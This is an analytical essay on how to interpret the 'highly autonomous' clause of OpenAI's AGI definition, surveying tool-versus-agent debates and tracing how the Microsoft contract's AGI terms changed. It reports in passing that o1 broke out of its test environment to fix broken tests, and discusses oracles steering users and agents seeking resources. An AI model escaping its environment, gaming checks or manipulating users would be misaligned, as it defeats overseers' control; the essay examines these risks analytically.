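On April 23, 2018, three weeks after Altman emailed the draft, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported on a conversation with Altman. According to her email in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, people inside OpenAI had seen the Dota agents improve sharply and were worried that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Staff therefore did associate the game with AGI, but Zilis tied their worry to how fast AI was improving and did not mention autonomy.

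The drafters found the agents remarkable for the complexity of the game they played, not for their independence. Chess programs had chosen their own moves for decades. Brockman told Congress that Dota showed how complex a game AI could now play, and told Fridman that OpenAI picked it because it was messier and closer to the real world than chess or Go. In the same interview he compared the agents to insects, which get around their surroundings very well but cannot learn calculus. An insect is autonomous but nowhere near general, so the agents illustrate the autonomy clause fairly well, though Brockman did not use them that way.

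OpenAI's founders also imagined independent agents before they had trained any on Dota. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft launch announcement, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, which described a future with "many independent agents working with many different humans". "Independent" may mean only that the agents are separate from one another, in contrast to a single AI under one owner. Still, the passage makes it less likely that the idea entered the Charter through the Dota project. The evidence for the Dota explanation is circumstantial and weak.

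### Another word for "automated"

The drafters may have meant only "automated" by "autonomous". The clause would then require autonomy of execution at most. It might require less, since a car wash is automated even though it does the same thing to every car.

In 2019, Brockman and Sutskever replaced "autonomous" with "automated" in the definition of AGI. They introduced the new wording with "which we define as" and did not present it as a change. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Brockman also contrasted an "automated system" with a flesh-and-blood human on the internet, so for him the term could cover programs that hold a conversation as well as simple machinery. The substitution was not part of a general change in usage that year. The summary of *Can The Current AI Boom Scale To AGI?*, a 2019 episode of the investment firm Greylock's podcast Greymatter with Brockman as a guest, still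 calls AGI "autonomous systems".

The swap shows how two of the founders were willing to paraphrase the definition in 2019, but it is weaker evidence of what a larger group had agreed to write the year before. The post was on a personal blog, and the two founders may have wanted a more familiar word for general readers. OpenAI did not change the Charter to match.

In the same post, Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company". A company decides what to make, whom to hire and which markets to leave, and does so for decades while its owners approve very few of the decisions, so it is much more than an automated process. In the interview with Fridman, Brockman argued that getting benefits out of a for-profit company is much like getting them out of an AGI. In both cases, he said, people have to set guardrails for something more powerful than any human that is "kind of autonomous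 in some ways". This is a rare case of a drafter calling AGI autonomous outside the definition, and the autonomy he describes is closest to autonomy of planning.

Brockman went further earlier in the interview. Asked whether society as a whole is a kind of intelligent system, he said that a company in some ways "has a will of its own" because it does things that none of its members individually set out to do. Applied literally to AGI, this would mean autonomy of ends, but he and Sutskever assumed in their post that an AGI has an operator who gives it goals.

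The company comparison therefore suggests that AGI would plan its own work, while "automated" and "minimal human input" require only that it carry out work autonomously. Brockman and Sutskever used all three descriptions in one blog post, eleven months after the Charter, and apparently saw no need to choose among them.

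## Whether autonomy belongs in a definition of AGI, 2012 to 2026

The words "highly autonomous" add nothing to the Charter's definition of AGI if every system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work has to be highly autonomous. Writers on AI safety were arguing about a version of this question in 2012, six years before the Charter, when they asked whether very capable AI must act on its own or could remain a tool that people consult.

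Autonomy could be unavoidable in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, no system could do most paid work well without autonomy, so the autonomy clause would be redundant. In the weak sense, a supervised system could do the work, but employers would soon replace it with one that needs no supervisor. The clause would then still exclude the supervised system, though perhaps not for long. Even a short period could matter, because OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival would typically take effect once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

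### Why paid work may already require autonomy

Many jobs involve taking responsibility for something over a long period with few instructions. The manager of a building site may start with a completion date, a budget and a set of drawings, and have to work out the rest over eighteen months. A machine that outperformed site managers would need autonomy in planning, whether or not a definition mentioned it. METR uses "AGI" for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even "complex, months-long projects". Its definition doesn't include the word "autonomous", but it is hard to see how a system could complete such projects without choosing its own intermediate goals.

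The same is true of a test from Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, which Morris and colleagues discuss. An AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million over several months. The test measures only money, but to pass it the AI would have to keep deciding what to sell and to whom.

The Charter's economic clause is less demanding because it covers only "most" work. Suppose again that the economy consists of 100 kinds of paid work, and that L of them require autonomy of planning. A system without that autonomy can beat people at 100 − L kinds at most, and it needs 51 to satisfy the clause. The clause therefore implies autonomy of planning only if L is at least 50. If L is 30, a system without it could still satisfy the clause by beating people at the other 70 kinds.

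L also depends on whether one divides work into jobs or tasks, and the Charter's word "work" could mean either. Running a building site is a job that requires planning, but it also includes tasks such as ordering concrete, checking invoices and writing safety reports. A person could hand over those tasks one at a time and keep the planning.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will remove the person in any case. In this essay, a tool AI only supplies information and leaves people to approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts for itself. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

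speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the human's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster the machine does the rest. Suppose a law firm spends ten hours on a contract, nine drafting it and one checking it, so h is 0.1. An AI that drafts nine times faster cuts the total to two hours, a fivefold gain. An AI that drafts instantly cuts it to one hour, a tenfold gain, which is the most possible while a lawyer still spends an hour checking. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a person who accounts for half the delay limits any speedup to twofold.

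The person working with an AI may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern adds that customers want results rather than advice, just as drivers who ask for directions would rather simply arrive.

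Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. The economic argument is therefore a forecast about which systems will outcompete others, and it does not show that system A, which needs a person to check every step, is impossible. If Gwern is right, employers will replace A with B once B exists, but until then A may satisfy the economic clause, leaving only the autonomy clause to keep it from counting as AGI. The argument is stronger if "outperform" covers speed and cost as well as quality, because a slow or expensive enough checker would then make A fail the economic clause too.

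Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always act as a tool by only answering, so it should never do worse, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It can also seek out experience to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. But this argument has less to do with the Charter than the economic one does, because many of the choices Gwern counts as actions happen inside the software, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. A program can make all of those choices while a person still checks every answer.

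### Tools that plan

The opposing view dates from 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the research institute now called MIRI for assuming that AGI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It gives each possible route a score and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore. He described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then explains that action to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can have the program explain the action instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run this way, and that a "tool-AGI" should therefore be the default picture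 of how AGI will work.

Such a tool can still plan. A tool-AGI asked how to run the building site would work out eighteen months of intermediate goals and present them for approval. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which appeared later that year, aptly calls systems of this kind "planning Oracles".

This makes tool AI an awkward example for showing that the autonomy clause adds something. If "highly autonomous" describes what a system is permitted to do, the clause clearly excludes a tool-AGI. But if it describes what a system is able to do, which fits the Charter better, a system that programmers could turn into an agent by changing one step may already qualify. Even then, Karnofsky's argument has some force, because producing a good plan doesn't prove that a system could carry it out for eighteen months while suppliers go bankrupt and workers quit.

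The post *Tools want to become agents* argues that the separation between tools and agents may not last. A tool looking for the best plan has to consider all the resources its owner controls, including the tool itself. Its best plan may well be for the owner to turn it into an agent, though the owner could still refuse.

Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would probably ignore safety theory as well, and that the right response was to use security measures to stop them. Because he did not argue that nobody would try to build agents, his claim that a tool-AGI is possible is compatible with Gwern's claim that agents will outcompete it.

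### Services without a central agent

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) also disputes the forecast. It proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single general agent. These would be a large collection of systems that each perform some kind of task. One service develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover nearly everything. Drexler gives translation as one example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe.

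In an earlier EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in his term as "general" does in "AGI". He avoided "AGI" because people who use it "mean AGI agent". The Charter dates from the same year, so its words "highly autonomous" may have made explicit what many readers already assumed.

If 60 services each beat people at one kind of work, together they could satisfy the economic clause, since the Charter refers to "systems". They would also have autonomy of execution if each finished its tasks without help. Whether they had autonomy of planning would depend on who decided which services to run and for what purpose. Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions, and argues that competition gives them little incentive to hand those decisions over.

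Part of Gwern's argument doesn't apply to this arrangement. Drexler distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding or monitoring it, and argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow down AI research because they can happen outside its main loop. A publisher who reads every translation before it goes out delays each one, but sampling fifty pages a week and adjusting the instructions would cause hardly any delay. The argument from Amdahl's law applies to people who must finish their work before the next step can start, so it gives employers a reason to want autonomy of execution but much less reason to get rid of an owner who sets the direction four times a year.

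Drexler's case is weaker where customers want to buy the planning itself. A property developer who needs a building finished might prefer one system that runs the site to a dozen services and a human manager. Drexler argues that high-level engineering design breaks down into subtasks that do not resemble the work of an agent, and site management might break down in the same way. His position depends on L being small, while METR's months-long projects suggest that it is large. If Drexler is right, the autonomy clause is nearly redundant when autonomy means execution, but it adds a real requirement when autonomy means planning.

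### Why the arguments stop short of autonomy of ends

These arguments give no reason to think that a system needs autonomy of ends to outperform people at work. Gwern's customers want an agent that makes money for them or drives them where they are going, so they set its aim. The user or programmer of Karnofsky's tool chooses the quantity it maximizes. Drexler argues that systems with bounded goals can provide the full range of services. An employer gains nothing from a site manager that stops working toward the completion of the building.

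These arguments lead to autonomy of ends only with a further premise about how AI develops. One possible premise is that training gives AI systems aims that nobody chose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. o1 showed initiative, but it was finding an unexpected means to an assigned end, which is autonomy of planning at most.

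Totschnig's view that an AI with a general understanding of the world might revise its final goal would also supply the missing premise. But even if one of these premises is true, it shows only that very capable systems tend to acquire aims of their own, not that they need such aims to do the work.

### Morris and colleagues: a separate scale

Researchers who have since written definitions of AGI disagree about where autonomy belongs. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave it out of the definition. They grade a system by its generality (the range of tasks it can do) and its performance (how it compares with people who have the relevant skill). The performance grades are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone).

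A separate autonomy scale describes how a person and an AI divide the work. The last column gives the kind of AI that Morris and colleagues think is likely to make each arrangement workable.

| Level | The AI's role | Who does what | Example | AI likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Using a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
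| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarizing a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives feedback or does subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
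| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that runs by itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues separate the scales because greater capability allows more autonomy but doesn't require it. A laboratory could build an AGI and let it work alone for only some uses, or for none. They compare this with driving: once cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will still take their driving tests in cars that don't. The separation also helps in judging risk, since the same AI poses different dangers in different roles. People may trust an AI consultant too much, while an AI agent may pursue the wrong aims or concentrate power. Morris and colleagues conclude that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It names its five levels after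 the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

In their review of OpenAI's definition, Morris and colleagues quote the words "highly autonomous" but discuss only the economic clause. They approve of its focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and of economic value as a possible yardstick. They object that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as those requiring artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no clear market value. Later they refer to the definition simply as a "threshold of labor replacement".

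Their scales nevertheless suggest that the autonomy clause may add little as a description of ability. They match OpenAI's threshold to Exceptional AGI, the level they think likely to make fully autonomous agents workable. If both judgments are right, a system that satisfied the economic clause would probably be able to work with full autonomy. But this depends on reading "outperform humans" as the 99th percentile. If beating the median professional is enough, the threshold is only Competent AGI, which they associate with collaborators rather than fully autonomous agents.

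Morris and colleagues' definition of full autonomy leaves room for human help. Their level 5 agent acts in line with people's wishes without continuous oversight and "knows when to consult humans". They also list knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a system needs to be general. By this standard, strictly "unaided" work would be a poor requirement for AGI, because it would penalize a system for asking a sensible question.

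Their treatment of generality has drawn criticism. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that systems are not simply narrow or general and proposed five degrees of generality instead. That objection doesn't affect the decision to measure autonomy separately.

### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This definition contains neither of the Charter's clauses. To make it measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of mental abilities, which most major intelligence tests now draw on. They test ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

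Each ability counts for 10 percent, divided among narrower abilities. For example, general knowledge is split into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 percent each. The total is the system's AGI score, and 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, and zero for storing long-term memories.

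Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and the specialized know-how that employers pay for. They do not intend the score to predict how much work AI will automate. They also point out that a technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

The scored ability closest to autonomy is planning, one of five narrower abilities within reasoning. It means "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal". The tester supplies the goal, and the system doesn't have to carry out the sequence, so Karnofsky's tool could get full marks.

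The definition includes memory storage, which long autonomous work depends on, but does not require autonomy itself. Without memory storage, a system has to relearn its situation in every interaction. Developers work around this by giving the system very long texts to read each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context.

Adding up the scores can hide such a gap, since a system with no long-term memory could still reach 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this and recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same theory of abilities but averages the scores in different ways to account for uneven profiles. A zero in one of ten abilities lowers an ordinary average by at most ten points, but it makes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of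 the scores, zero.

Aguilera Briones observes that the structure of the tests excludes autonomous agency, but that the definition does not specify whether it is enough for an AI to perform when prompted. The problem comes from the way psychologists test people, in which an examiner chooses the questions, presents them one at a time and says when to stop. If an AI may take the tests on the same terms, a system that needs a person to brief it at every step could score 100 percent and count as AGI.

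Hendrycks and colleagues put autonomy and economic value in separate definitions, which cover kinds of AI that may arrive before or after AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can conduct all AI research without human input. "Replacement AI" performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which makes human labor economically obsolete.

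The definition of Replacement AI does not explicitly require autonomy, and it hardly needs to. Supervising a machine is human labor, so a Replacement AI that needed supervisors would create jobs wherever it ran. The claim that economic performance implies autonomy is therefore much more convincing for a definition that covers "almost all tasks" than for the Charter's, which covers "most" work.

### Aguirre: a reason not to build it

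In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI by reading the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses autonomy to mean "independence of action", which covers execution and probably planning, but not choosing one's own ultimate aims. According to the essay's summary, full AGI would have all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people.

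Like the Charter's definition, this one requires a system to meet every condition, and system A fails both definitions for the same reason. But OpenAI was defining a system it would attempt to build, while Aguirre wants to identify what nobody should build yet. The website of *Keep the Future Human* calls for a halt to systems that combine high levels of all three properties until people can guarantee that such systems are secure. In the meantime, Aguirre recommends building powerful tools, which would lack at least one of the three.

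If AI cannot do most valuable work without autonomy, the autonomy clause is redundant, and the proposed halt would give up most of the economic benefit. If Gwern is right that tools will lose to agents, people could have much of the benefit without agents, but governments would have to restrain companies that stood to profit from building them. The proposal would be easiest to carry out if Drexler is right, since companies would then have little market incentive to break the rule.

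*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects to autonomy whether or not the system is general. It ranks agents on a scale, from those that follow code written by their developers to those that need little input from developers or users, and argues that people give up more control at each step. Its objection would apply to system C, which works entirely alone but beats people at only 30 kinds of work, though Aguirre's objection might not, since C is less general.

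### Google DeepMind's answer in 2026

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, ask whether AGI has to be "agentic". Two of them, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, also worked with Morris on the earlier scales. The paper's definition of AGI requires roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks and does not mention autonomy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), another Google DeepMind paper, likewise proposes tracking progress through a list of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

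Genewein and colleagues say AGI does not, in theory, have to be agentic. An "oracle" could answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing goals of its own, and other designs might only explain observations or consider only the near future. But they expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents, because human oversight is slow and expensive and there is economic pressure to reduce it. They agree with Karnofsky about what is possible and with Gwern about what companies will probably build. If they are right, the autonomy clause excludes some systems that could otherwise count as AGI, though those systems may not matter for long. They do not estimate how strong the economic pressure is, which tests of AI on real paid work could help measure.

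They also doubt that an oracle is as passive as it sounds. A question-answering system that people keep consulting affects the world through its text, so in a sense it is already an agent. If its goal is to make accurate predictions, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer users toward questions with predictable answers. This counts against Karnofsky's view that a tool has no reason to trick anyone. The oracle is still not a worker, however, because somebody has to act on its answers.

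Genewein and colleagues add that agents with less human correction rely more on "internal objectives", which raises the risk that they will pursue intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, in unintended ways. This is closer to autonomy of ends, but they present it as a danger of removing oversight, not as a condition for AGI.

One of their ideas could help make "highly autonomous" measurable. They consider defining superintelligence as a system that performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They decide against this definition, partly because it may be much more demanding, but the same comparison would work for less capable systems. Suppose a laboratory gives systems A and B the same 100 projects. A completes 10 alone and 85 with a supervisor, while B completes 80 alone and 84 with one. Without the supervisor, A completes 75 fewer projects and B only 4 fewer.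 A definition could set a maximum for that difference. Tasks that take an hour would test autonomy of execution, and projects that take months would also test autonomy of planning.

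## The Microsoft contract and the profit benchmark, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Its license was to cover only what OpenAI built before AGI, so the meaning of AGI now affected who could sell OpenAI's technology. Over the next seven years, the two companies changed the test for AGI, who would apply it, and which rights depended on the result.

| Period | Test for AGI | Who judges | What depends on it |
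|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The Charter's definition, almost word for word | OpenAI's non-profit board | Microsoft's license, which does not cover AGI |
| From 2023 | Reportedly a profit benchmark of about $100 billion, added to the economic wording | The same board, according to OpenAI's website | Unclear, because accounts conflict |
| From October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declares AGI, and an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and the sharing of revenue |
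| From April 2026 | None mentioned | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing, unless the term on research methods survived |

### A license for "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. Its solution, announced on July 22, 2019, was to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft also got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, according to GeekWire.

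The 36-page contract stayed secret until May 2026, when it became an exhibit at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The autonomy clause was part of a commercial agreement as well as a mission statement. The contract uses "highly autonomous", although Brockman and Sutskever had written "automated systems" in a March 2019 blog post. The lawyers probably just copied the official wording, so the choice is little evidence that anyone discussed what the words required.

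The contract does differ from the Charter in one respect, as it refers to "a system" instead of "systems". A collection of specialized services could together satisfy the Charter's economic clause, but under the contract somebody would first have to argue that the collection was one system. With Microsoft's license at stake, the two sides could have argued for a long time over this difference, though it may be only grammatical.

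OpenAI said on its website that its non-profit board, which then had six members, would determine when "we've attained AGI", as VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported. OpenAI added that AGI was "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

This gave the two companies opposite interests in the word "autonomous", because every extra requirement read into it prolonged Microsoft's license. Suppose OpenAI had built system B, which beats people at most paid work after a single brief at the start. If "highly autonomous" meant autonomy of execution, B was AGI and Microsoft had no right to it. If it required autonomy of planning and B could not handle a broad brief, B was still "pre-AGI" and Microsoft could sell it.

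No single reading of "autonomous" was good for OpenAI in both its Charter and its contract with Microsoft. The Charter pledges that OpenAI will stop competing with a rival that gets close to AGI, and a strict reading lets OpenAI keep competing. But under the contract, a strict reading left Microsoft with rights to OpenAI's best systems.

The board's independence also came into question. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, who returned within days, and most of its members left. According to GeekWire's report of his testimony, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objected to two candidates for the new board and suggested a third, who later joined it. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice. Still, Microsoft had some influence over who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and it stood to lose if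 they decided that it had.

### What the 2023 agreement reportedly required

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the companies revised their agreement. The revised text does not appear to be public. Most of what outsiders know about its AGI term comes from a December 2024 article in The Information, a technology news site, which relied on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors.

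Willison quotes the article as saying that AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, a total of about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a summary of the same article, describes the profit requirement as an addition to the existing definition of AGI as AI that could outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

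Many retellings are less precise. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumes that the $100 billion is annual profit, though it acknowledges that its author could not read the original article. The reported figure is total profit, which a company making $10 billion a year would reach in ten years.

Thurrott also describes the test as OpenAI "generating" the profits, but the reported wording concerns systems with the *ability* to generate them. A new system could in principle have that ability as soon as OpenAI finished it, before anyone had paid for it.

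Fanatical Futurist's *Microsoft and OpenAI agree a financial definition of AGI of 100 billion* (2025) adds that the AI would have to earn the money "presumably by itself". This would put autonomy back into the test, but the sentence Willison quotes contains no such requirement. The guess may have come from the post's discussion of testing an AI by having it build and run a business.

If The Information's wording follows the contract, a system had to be able to earn $100 billion in profits to count as AGI, but it also had to meet the rest of the definition. The words "only when" make the profits a necessary condition, and the most common mistake is to treat them as the whole definition.

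### Where the $100 billion came from

Evidence at the 2026 trial supports the view that the figure of about $100 billion was money owed to investors. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and Microsoft's cap, called its target redemption amount, was $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) cites a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board for this, and Nadella confirmed the $92 billion figure in court. If the "earliest investors" were mainly Microsoft, with a few smaller backers, $92 billion fits well with "about $100 billion".

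OpenAI's total obligations to investors were much larger than the benchmark, so it could have reached the benchmark before paying everyone. An expert witness for Musk testified that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their target amounts. OpenAI might also have needed more than $100 billion in profits for the early investors to receive $100 billion, if others were taking a share at the same time.

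The profit threshold may also have risen over time. According to the memo, Microsoft's amount would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Four such increases would take it from $92 billion to about $191 billion. It is unclear from the reports whether the contract tied AGI to a fixed sum or to whatever the investors were entitled to. In the second case, the threshold for AGI would have risen every year regardless of progress in AI.

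It is also unclear what would have happened once OpenAI passed the test. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the court that the 2023 terms had expanded Microsoft's access to include AGI. According to The Decoder, a source had told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Yet in early 2024 OpenAI still described AGI on its website as excluded from Microsoft's licenses. Molo was arguing a case and The Information's source was anonymous, but their accounts agree, and OpenAI may not have updated its website. If they were right, Microsoft would have lost much less from OpenAI passing the benchmark than most commentary assumed.

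### A supervised assistant that earns the money

The profit benchmark does not depend on how much help a system needs, so OpenAI could reach it without making its systems more autonomous. If 250 million people paid $20 a month for an assistant that acts only on request and whose answers need checking, OpenAI would receive $60 billion a year in revenue. If it kept 20 percent of that as profit, it would make $12 billion a year and reach $100 billion after eight years and four months.

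Customers do the checking, so its cost never appears in OpenAI's accounts, and OpenAI's profits look the same as if no checking were needed.

Autonomy would presumably still affect the price of a system. A business might pay $20 a month for help with its payroll and $2,000 a month for a system that runs the payroll office, since the second saves a salary. Other things being equal, a highly autonomous system should therefore reach $100 billion sooner than an assistant. But profit is only a rough sign of autonomy, because a company can make up for a low price with more customers.

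The opposite case is a fully autonomous system that OpenAI sells at cost. It could run payroll offices and building sites all over the world without making a profit. Because the benchmark refers to the "ability" to generate profits, OpenAI could argue that the system was able to earn $100 billion and that OpenAI had chosen not to charge more. Somebody would then have to estimate what customers would have paid. The benchmark also partly measures how much competition OpenAI has, because competitors with equally good systems might force the price down to cost. OpenAI's system would then lose its ability to generate large profits without getting any worse at the work.

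In 2018, OpenAI warned prospective investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Yet by 2023 it had reportedly agreed to use a profit benchmark to determine when AGI had been achieved.

The supervised assistant could have counted as AGI under the 2023 agreement only if the companies had dropped the words "highly autonomous". In that case, an assistant that beat people at most paid work and could earn $100 billion was AGI even if somebody had to check every step. If the words were still there, the assistant was not AGI no matter how much it earned. The benchmark's only effect would then be to stop a highly autonomous system from counting as AGI until it was profitable enough.

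The Decoder's summary of the definition omits "highly autonomous". This is weak evidence that the phrase was dropped, because the summary is a paraphrase that also has "commercially valuable" where the 2019 contract has "economically valuable". The 2019 contract makes it somewhat more likely that the phrase survived, since companies that amend a contract often leave its definitions in place and add to them.

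### Why two companies might prefer to count money

Willison thinks that an agreement that depends on AGI needs "something a little more concrete" than the Charter's definition. This is a good argument for the benchmark. Suppose OpenAI's board had declared under the 2019 terms that system B was AGI, and Microsoft had sued. A judge would have had to decide which jobs make up "most" economically valuable work and whether a system whose manager looks in once a month is "highly" autonomous. Researchers have disagreed about such questions for years, whereas profits appear in audited accounts.

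The benchmark can also be read as protection for investors. Without it, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI early and withheld its newest systems from Microsoft, which had paid for much of the work. The benchmark let Microsoft keep its license until OpenAI had systems that could pay Microsoft back in full. On this reading, the companies tied a test of investors' returns to the word "AGI" because the license was already set to end at AGI.

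That protection was generous. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court documents, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap on investors' returns was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining. When The Information described the benchmark, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The weak point in the argument is again the word "ability", which made the reported trigger harder to check than a total of past profits would have been. An accountant can add up past profits, but judging the ability to make future ones requires a forecast, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had strong reasons to forecast differently. Even actual profits depend partly on a company's choices. In its 2018 offer to investors, OpenAI reserved the right to reinvest all its cash flow in research, and a company that spends everything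 it earns on research shows no profit. A system's earnings are also hard to separate from what the company earns through its sales staff and brand.

### Suleyman's test

Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 test is based on money but also requires autonomy, because an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million with little human help. The required gain of $900,000 is about 110,000 times smaller than the profit benchmark, but the assistant with 250 million subscribers would still fail because it cannot run a business on its own.

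The two tests differ in who has to do the work. OpenAI could reach the $100 billion benchmark with thousands of employees, a famous product and a system that only answers questions. In Suleyman's test, those employees would count as human help. His test therefore requires autonomy in planning but not in choosing goals, because a person gives the AI its goal.

Suleyman's test also has problems as a definition of AGI. A system could pass it by making money in one business and still fail the economic clause because it couldn't do most economically valuable work. A system could also pass by luck. If it staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold payout, it would end up with $1 million one time in ten. An examiner could deal with this by running the test ten times and requiring, say, eight successes. "Little" human help is about as vague as "highly" autonomous,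 but an examiner could replace it with a limit on hours.

OpenAI and Microsoft could have done something similar in their contract by combining the profit figure with a limit on the hours that customers and staff spent supervising the system. Counting those hours across millions of customers would have been difficult, and neither company had an obvious commercial reason to do it. Microsoft wanted a return on its investment, whether the money came from a closely supervised assistant or an autonomous one.

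### The expert panel

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made.

By then, less depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, those rights would no longer be exclusive, OpenAI's programming interface would no longer have to run only on Microsoft's cloud, and the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement would end. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

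An expert panel can judge autonomy better than an accountant can. It could give a system a six-month project, track how often people had to step in, and decide whether that was consistent with "highly autonomous". If the contract still contained that phrase, the panel's members would have been the first people formally required to interpret it. But the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, as *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* pointed out.

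The panel would start work only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could reject a premature declaration, but it had no announced power to act if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it. This suited Microsoft, which would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue once the panel agreed that AGI had arrived.

It is not clear what became of the profit benchmark. GeekWire reports that the new agreement removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. A benchmark defined by the "maximum" profit to which Microsoft was entitled could then no longer work as before. The companies may have written a fixed number into the contract, gone back to the 2019 wording or agreed on something new.

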